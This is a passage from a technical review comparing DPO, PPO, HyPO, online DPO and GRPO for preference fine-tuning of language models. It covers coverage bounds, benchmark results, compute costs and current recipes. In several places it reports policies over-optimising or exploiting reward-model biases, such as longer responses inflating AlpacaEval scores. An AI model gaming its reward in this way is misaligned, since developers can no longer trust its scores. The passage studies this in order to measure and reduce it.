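Removing the length bias does not remove over-optimisation. When Rafailov and colleagues added the same length penalty to DPO on the Reddit data, the win rate still rose and then fell, and at small KL divergences the corrected model did worse than the ordinary one. They also found that smaller models relied more on length, perhaps because a model with limited capacity learns the simplest feature first. Developers can penalise length because it is easy to measure, but there is no obvious formula for penalising other errors.

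### Coverage

A more general remedy has to deal with the gap between the responses in the data and those that the policy may produce. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analyse this gap for comparisons whose responses come from the reference policy. *Global coverage* means that no possible policy makes any response more than $C$ times as likely as the reference policy does:

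$$\max_{x,\,y}\ \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C \quad\text{for every policy } \pi$$

*Local coverage* asks for this only from policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

"The Importance of Online Data: Understanding Preference Fine-tuning via Coverage" proves that DPO needs global coverage, which requires the reference policy to give some probability to every possible response. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never produces C. People like A and B equally, so the ideal policy is the reference policy and both implicit rewards should be 0. Training makes a small mistake and leaves both at −0.1, with $\beta = 1$. The margin between A and B is still correct, but their probabilities are now $0.5 \times e^{-0.1} = 0.452$ each, and the remaining 9.5% goes to C. Because the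 reference policy never produces C, the KL divergence is infinite. The DPO loss has no term that penalizes this, since it is computed only from A and B.

Reinforcement learning does look at C, because the policy samples it and pays the penalty. This gives a limit on how far the policy can go. Let the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$. The trained policy must do at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference policy, which has no penalty. Its penalty therefore cannot exceed its gain in learned reward, and that gain is at most $2R$:

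$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}$$

Local coverage is enough for reinforcement learning, because only the responses that such a policy might produce matter. If the reward error on the reference policy's responses has a mean square of $\epsilon$, the loss in value is at most of order $C\sqrt{\epsilon}$ for both methods, where $C$ is the coverage constant. DPO needs the global constant in that bound, whereas reinforcement learning can use the local one, which is never larger.

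Reinforcement learning would fail on the same example if the reward model could give C an unlimited score. Song and colleagues consider the assumption of a bounded reward fair because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, while nothing similar limits DPO's implicit reward.

Neither of the theorem's two guarantees is strong for a real language model. Since a language model gives every response some probability, DPO's infinite divergence becomes a large finite one. But a single summary with a reference probability of one in a trillion is enough to raise the global $C$ to a trillion, which makes the bound for DPO too loose to be useful. The local constant can also be huge, because a policy that writes that summary half the time and otherwise follows the reference policy has a KL divergence of only about 13, less than that of OpenAI's final 1.3-billion-parameter policy. Song and colleagues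 acknowledge that a bounded divergence is not enough by itself, and assume that the local constant is reasonably small.

DPO can also change the probability of a response that does not appear in the data. In another of their examples, the policy scores each response by a weighted sum of two features, which are (1, 0) for the first response, (0.5, 0.5) for the second and (0, 1) for the third. The reference policy gives all three the same probability. Suppose that the data contain only the first two and that the log-odds in favour of the second are 1. With $\beta = 1$, fitting this preference gives the three responses probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%, so both of the compared responses have lost probability to the third. If people value what the second feature measures, the third response is the best and DPO has correctly favoured it, but if they wanted an even mix of the two features, DPO has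 given it too much probability.

### Adding the KL penalty back to DPO

If DPO fails because it doesn't measure the KL penalty on the policy's own output, one remedy is to measure it there. Song and colleagues do this with hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which computes the DPO loss on the recorded pairs. At each step, HyPO also samples responses from the current policy, uses them to estimate the KL divergence from the reference policy, and adds that estimate, weighted by $\lambda$, to the loss. The samples don't need labels, so HyPO needs no reward model.

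They trained Pythia models for one epoch on the Reddit comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate | DPO KL divergence | HyPO KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

HyPO also stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO when the larger model was trained for five epochs. On general chat with Llama 3 8B Instruct, HyPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% for the original model. On MT-Bench, which uses two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

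So the missing penalty explains only part of DPO's problems, because HyPO's win rates on the summaries were still below published results for PPO. Unlabelled samples can show that the policy has drifted from the reference model, but not whether its new responses are good.

### Online and iterative DPO

Labelling the new responses supplies that information. A typical round has four steps:

1. The current policy generates two or more responses to each prompt in a batch.
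2. A person, a reward model or a language model acting as judge compares them.
3. The better response becomes the chosen one and the worse the rejected one. With many responses per prompt, developers often keep only the best and the worst.
4. The policy takes DPO training steps on the new pairs, and the next round starts from the updated policy.

*Online* DPO generates and labels new pairs for every small batch. *Iterative* DPO generates and labels a large set of pairs at once, trains on all of it, and then generates the next set.

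Some developers keep the original reference policy throughout, while others replace it with the latest policy at the start of each round. With exact optimisation and an unchanged reward, the first round multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a constant for each prompt. If the resulting policy becomes the new reference, the second round multiplies by the same factor again. Two rounds give the same policy as a single round with half the $\beta$, and ten rounds the same as one with a tenth of it. The penalty no longer limits the total distance from the original policy, so over-optimisation can occur even when each round changes the policy only slightly.

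Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, studied when it helps to train on new responses sampled from the current policy, using small artificial problems as well as language models. They found that it generally helps when good responses are rare under the reference policy. If the reference policy already produces good responses often, training on existing data can be enough, and even plain fine-tuning on good responses works well.

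If the best kind of response has a probability of 0.1% under the reference policy, only about one recorded pair in 500 contains an example. Once training has raised that probability to 5%, nearly one in ten new pairs sampled from the policy does. New pairs therefore provide more comparisons in the region where the policy can still improve.

Tajwar and colleagues also found a benefit from losses that, like DPO's, push down the probability of bad responses. This benefit adds to the one from fresh samples, which is an argument for combining them with DPO. Sampling takes time, but developers can save some of it by taking several training steps on each batch before generating another.

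In these methods, a reward model trained on the old comparisons usually provides the labels, as in the summarisation experiments by Swamy and colleagues. The policy is then optimised against an explicit reward model and can exploit that model's mistakes, as a policy trained with PPO can. These methods also lose much of DPO's simplicity, because the developer must again train a reward model and generate text.

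Human labels on new responses correct the reward as well as the policy. OpenAI's 2020 comparisons included such labels for more than 8,000 pairs from the two policies with KL divergences of 9.4 and 19.0. These pairs covered the region where the earlier reward model was starting to be tested. The final model also had better training settings and cleaner data, so we can't tell from its results how much these labels contributed.

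The bound from Aouad and colleagues suggests that such labels eventually become necessary. It limits any policy that learns from $M$ comparisons, no matter how many responses the policy samples during training. In their model, labels from a reward model trained on those same comparisons do not increase $M$.

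## Direct experimental comparisons and current use

Both methods can go wrong on responses that nobody compared, and theory alone does not predict which one will produce the better policy. DPO beat PPO in the first direct tests, in 2023, but two larger studies in 2024 found the reverse. Since 2025, researchers have mostly compared algorithms, including versions of DPO, that all learn from the same reward model.

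### The original DPO experiments

Rafailov and colleagues trained two policies on the OpenAI team's Reddit comparisons, one with DPO and one with PPO, starting from the same supervised checkpoint of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. GPT-4 then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, both at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token. At higher temperatures, which make the choice of tokens more random, DPO's win rate fell much less than PPO's.

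Human raters also compared the two policies directly and preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. With 272 responses, the standard error is about 3 percentage points if the responses are independent, so DPO's lead over this PPO policy is probably not due to chance.

The team then gave both policies news articles to summarize instead of Reddit posts. At temperature 0, DPO beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO 26%. At 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%. PPO's training on extra unlabelled Reddit posts did not give it an advantage on news.

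GPT-4's judgements depended on the wording of its prompt. On the pairs of summaries that the human raters saw, GPT-4 chose DPO's summary 54% of the time when the prompt asked for a concise summary, and 47% when it asked only about the important points. Rafailov and colleagues used the first prompt for their main results because, with the second, GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. That was reasonable, but changing the prompt moved the result by seven points, more than DPO's four-point lead on the Reddit posts.

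The PPO policy was also a weak baseline. Raters preferred the supervised model's summaries to PPO's 43% of the time, so PPO was only modestly better than the model it started from. In 2020, OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter PPO policy beat the human-written summaries about 70% of the time, although people judged that comparison.

In the DPO paper's dialogue experiment, the researchers had no working PPO policy to compare against, because the publicly available one they tried did not beat the base Pythia 2.8B model at any prompt or temperature they found. They used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute for PPO, and DPO did about as well or better.

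In a third experiment, GPT-2 Large completed film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Across 22 training runs, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence. DPO also outperformed PPO when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores, so a poor reward model cannot fully explain the gap. No policy can do better than the exact optimum of the objective that both methods share, so PPO must have failed to reach it.

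### The 2024 studies that favoured PPO

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out that ChatGPT and Claude had been trained with PPO, while DPO led many academic benchmarks. They tested whether better tuning would help PPO. When they trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, GPT-4 judged PPO's answer better than DPO's in 42% of comparisons and worse in 30%, with the rest tied. PPO's lead over iterative DPO was smaller, at 36% to 28%.

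The gaps were largest in competitive programming. On the CodeContests problems, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and could submit ten of them. Code Llama 34B solved 15.2% of the test problems after supervised training and 22.4% after PPO. It solved 3.2% after iterative DPO and 0% after ordinary DPO, which left it producing meaningless fragments of code.

These results provide little evidence about Bradley-Terry reward models, because the experiments did not use any. On the programming tasks, PPO's reward came directly from running the code against test cases, so PPO had no learned reward to exploit. Its advantage also depended on the size of the model. On introductory problems from APPS, another programming benchmark, PPO raised the 34-billion-parameter model's score from 38.6% to 44.4%, but the 7-billion-parameter model scored 30.0% before PPO and 29.4% after it.

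Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the two methods more directly. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, and used five preference datasets. For each dataset they trained one policy with DPO and another with PPO, using a reward model fitted to the same pairs. They tuned the settings of both methods in pilot runs. The table shows average scores over six groups of benchmarks. The supervised model they started from scored 56.8.

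| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher on all five, by an average of 0.7 points, a small but statistically significant difference. The paper also gives two scores, 62.2 and 61.7, for what it describes as the same PPO setup on UltraFeedback. That 0.5-point discrepancy is nearly as large as PPO's average lead.

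The gaps on individual skills were wider. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points on safety came almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On each of the other datasets, their safety scores were within a point.

### How much the data and the reward model matter

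Better data made more difference than the algorithm. In the table, DPO on UltraFeedback beats PPO on any of the other four datasets. Ivison and colleagues tried DPO on 14 datasets, and average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Larger datasets did not always score higher. Half a million pairs derived from votes on web posts gave 56.9, while 60,908 pairs from UltraFeedback, which rates several qualities of each response separately, gave the best score.

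The best policy scored 62.8, or 6.0 points above the supervised model. DPO on UltraFeedback accounts for 4.2 of those points (70%), switching from DPO to PPO for another 1.2 (20%), and enlarging the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters for the last 0.6 (10%). These shares would change with a worse dataset or a different order of steps.

A survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), instead quotes an 8% improvement from better data and 2.5% from PPO. Comparing those figures is misleading because they are the largest gains on different skills (instruction following and truthfulness for data, mathematics for PPO). The survey also says the study showed that DPO can match PPO on high-quality data. But PPO's lead on UltraFeedback, the best of the datasets, was 1.2 points, as large as on any other.

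The reward model's contribution was surprisingly small. When the two reward models chose the best of 16 responses, the 70-billion-parameter one raised the supervised model's average by 10.3 points and the 13-billion-parameter one by 5.8. Most of that advantage disappeared in PPO training, except on grade-school mathematics, where the score rose from 53% to 58%. Training the smaller reward model on more varied data raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the resulting policy was slightly worse. Malik and colleagues later found a similarly weak connection between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the PPO policy.

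PPO benefited more from the larger reward model when its prompts were similar to the test questions. When the prompts came from the training set of the mathematics benchmark used for testing, the policy scored 62%, compared with 46% for the supervised model.

With Llama 3 8B, the order was the same. DPO scored 64.1, PPO 64.9, and PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model 65.8. (One sentence in the paper says DPO did better than PPO here, but the scores contradict it.) Adding mathematics and coding prompts to the last run lowered the average to 58.9, which shows that a seemingly harmless change can still badly damage a PPO run.

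### Comparisons since 2025

Many recent studies replace PPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, so GRPO needs no value function.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) with DPO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For chat, an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model scored responses to 1,000 user prompts, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring response to each prompt. In the offline version, the starting model wrote all the responses. In the other versions, the team regularly replaced the model that wrote them with the current policy. They trained separate policies on mathematics, where a program checked the answers.

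| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| DPO, writer replaced every 10 updates | 81.6 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| DPO, writer replaced every update | 83.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

Fresh responses improved DPO far more than switching to GRPO did. Swamy and colleagues had found a smaller gain from fresh responses in summarization. The model that generates the responses doesn't have to be fully up to date, at least for mathematics, where replacing it every 100 updates worked as well as replacing it after every update. The very high AlpacaEval scores call for some caution, because responses grew longer during training and Lanchantin and colleagues suspect that the policies partly exploited the reward model's bias toward longer responses.

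In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) reached a different ranking. They also used the same reward model for every algorithm, and DPO's pairs came from the policy being trained. The table shows their averages on three chat benchmarks for policies that answer without first writing out a plan.

| Starting model, after supervised training | No preference training | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
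|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 | 19.3 | 25.2 | 32.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.0 | 19.0 | 26.5 | 31.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 18.5 | 26.1 | 37.4 | 35.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 17.1 | 21.3 | 28.6 | 31.8 |

PPO beat DPO by 6 to 11 points, a much larger gap than in the 2024 study with matched pairs. When Bhaskar and colleagues skipped supervised training, the better method depended on the base model. On Llama, PPO raised the chat average from −28.4 to 7.3, while DPO raised it only to −24.0. On Qwen, DPO raised it from −19.8 to 0.9, while PPO left the model slightly worse.

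In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model that writes plans for another program to carry out had a success rate of 21% after DPO and 18% after GRPO. The paper's explanation is that the size of the reward varies between instructions, which matters less to DPO because it only ranks plans for the same instruction. GRPO already subtracts the average reward for each instruction, so the explanation can only concern how widely rewards are spread around that average. The experiment involved no human preferences, and a three-point gap on one unusual task is weak evidence about chat models.

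### Why the results conflict

Some of these studies compare complete procedures and others compare only optimisers. Ivison's team gave DPO and PPO the same labelled pairs, and PPO had to learn its reward from them. In the 2025 chat experiments, online DPO, PPO and GRPO all used an existing reward model, so the results for online DPO are not evidence for or against training directly on human comparisons without a reward model.

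Poor tuning explains part of PPO's weak early results. Xu and colleagues first ran PPO on Code Llama 34B with a batch size of 64, and the model's score on the introductory APPS problems fell from 38.6% to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages within each batch brought the score back to 38.1%. Larger batches then raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained one raised it to 44.4%.

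The same changes made little difference on dialogue, where PPO outscored DPO even without them. An independent reward model gave PPO 0.706 before the changes and 0.718 after them, and gave DPO 0.611.

DPO needs tuning too. Lambert recalls that it caught on only after people discovered that it needs surprisingly low learning rates. The original experiments barely tuned $\beta$, so they may understate DPO's performance as well as PPO's. Using identical settings everywhere doesn't remove the need for tuning. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) did this for models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and acknowledges that the settings may not suit every size.

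The source of the compared responses can matter even more. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with labels for both safety and helpfulness, starting from a version fine-tuned on general instructions. They evaluated the results using scorers published with the dataset.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| General supervised training only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
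| Then PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| Then DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| Then supervised training on the dataset's safe responses, and PPO | 99.6% | 4.47 |
| Then supervised training on the dataset's safe responses, and DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of iterative DPO | 99.9% | −2.96 |

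DPO can look either unsafe or nearly as safe as PPO, depending on the starting model and the preference pairs. Even with fresh responses, iterative DPO was much less helpful than PPO, though slightly safer. In the original Reddit experiment, by contrast, the compared summaries came from models similar to the reference policy, which suited DPO.

The choice of benchmark can reverse a ranking. In the experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO beat GRPO by 8 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost by 4 on Arena-Hard. Bhaskar and colleagues also used IFEval, where a program checks whether a response follows simple instructions such as avoiding commas. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B, DPO scored 51.4, PPO 42.0 and GRPO 36.8, the opposite of the order on chat. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which has trouble judging whether a response follows such instructions. Harder optimisation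 against that model raised chat scores, but IFEval detected failures that the model had missed.

Ivison and colleagues found that the best point to stop a single PPO run depended on the benchmark. Over three passes through the prompts, the AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising, but performance was best on IFEval after half a pass and on mathematics after one. Choosing when to stop by AlpacaEval 2 alone would therefore have produced a policy that was worse at both IFEval and mathematics than earlier ones from the same run.

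### What each method costs

| | DPO on recorded pairs | Online DPO with a reward model | GRPO with a reward model | PPO with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks in use while the policy trains | Policy, reference (or its saved log-probabilities) | Policy, reference, reward model | Policy, reference, reward model | Policy, reference, reward model, value function |
| New responses for each prompt | None | At least two | A group | At least one |
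| Responses used in each update, per prompt | Two | Two | The whole group | All that it generated |

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) calls PPO's need to keep four models in step computationally brittle.

Ivison and colleagues report the clearest training times. Training their 13-billion-parameter policy on UltraFeedback took about nine hours with DPO. The alternative took about nine times as long in total, with ten hours to fit the reward model and three days for PPO. They ran PPO on 256 TPU chips and other jobs on either 128 or 256, so the ratio in chip-hours may be higher. According to the 2026 survey, PPO takes four to eight times the resources of the simpler methods.

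Generating text took up more than 95% of PPO's training time. Processing eight times as many prompts at once shortened a run from 60 hours to 12, but PPO's average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, which erased most of its small lead over DPO, which had scored 61.0 on the same data. None of these studies gave DPO and PPO equal amounts of compute, so we can't tell from them how well DPO would have done if its developers had used the difference for more tuning or better data.

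Online DPO loses much of offline DPO's computational saving, but it still trains on only two responses per prompt, which takes less memory than training on the whole group of responses, as GRPO does. If the developer only occasionally updates the model that generates responses, other machines can generate the next batches while training continues.

Human labelling costs the same at the start. After that, only ordinary DPO needs new labels for every prompt that the developer adds.

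### Which methods developers use

Most public accounts of current recipes concern models whose weights anyone can download. Lambert names Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B as models that used DPO or a variant in 2023 and 2024. Bhaskar and colleagues describe the Llama 3 recipe as several stages with millions of examples, including rejection sampling, which keeps only the best of several responses, and repeated rounds of preference training.

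Human comparisons have become less common in these recipes. According to Lambert, most popular datasets for DPO and related methods now use ratings from a strong language model instead. Tülu 3's developers made sure in late 2024 that some responses came from the model they were training. In 2025, the developers of SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3 dropped that requirement and relied instead on a large difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses.

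The other major change is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks an answer against a known solution or runs the code. The program supplies the reward, so no Bradley-Terry model is needed. Tülu 3's developers used both this method and DPO. According to Lanchantin and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1's developers applied GRPO in 2025 to problems with checkable answers and also trained on tasks without them. A chat model still needs some source of preferences for requests that no program can mark, such as writing an email.

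Advice to developers varies. Lambert recommends that most people start with synthetic pairs and a method such as DPO, and considers the choice of algorithm much less important than the initial model and the data. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* reports that practitioners usually reserve DPO for models that are already well behaved and for clean data, and identifies DPO's sensitivity to wrong labels as the main barrier to replacing PPO at large scale. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recommends SimPO by default, and PPO when the preference data cover too few of the responses that matter. SimPO is a variant of DPO that has no reference policy, corrects for length and sets a target margin.

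Combining a learned reward with checks by a program can prevent one skill from improving at another's expense. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with online DPO on chat alone, its MATH-500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on chat and mathematics together raised it to 57.3 and gave an Arena-Hard score of 57.1, compared with 50.4 for chat alone. Bhaskar and colleagues found a less favourable trade-off with GRPO on Llama 3.1 8B. An equal mix of chat and mathematics prompts raised the MATH-500 score from 18.8 to 21.4 but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 46.7 to 36.6. They kept the number of training steps fixed, so the mixed run included only about half as much chat training.
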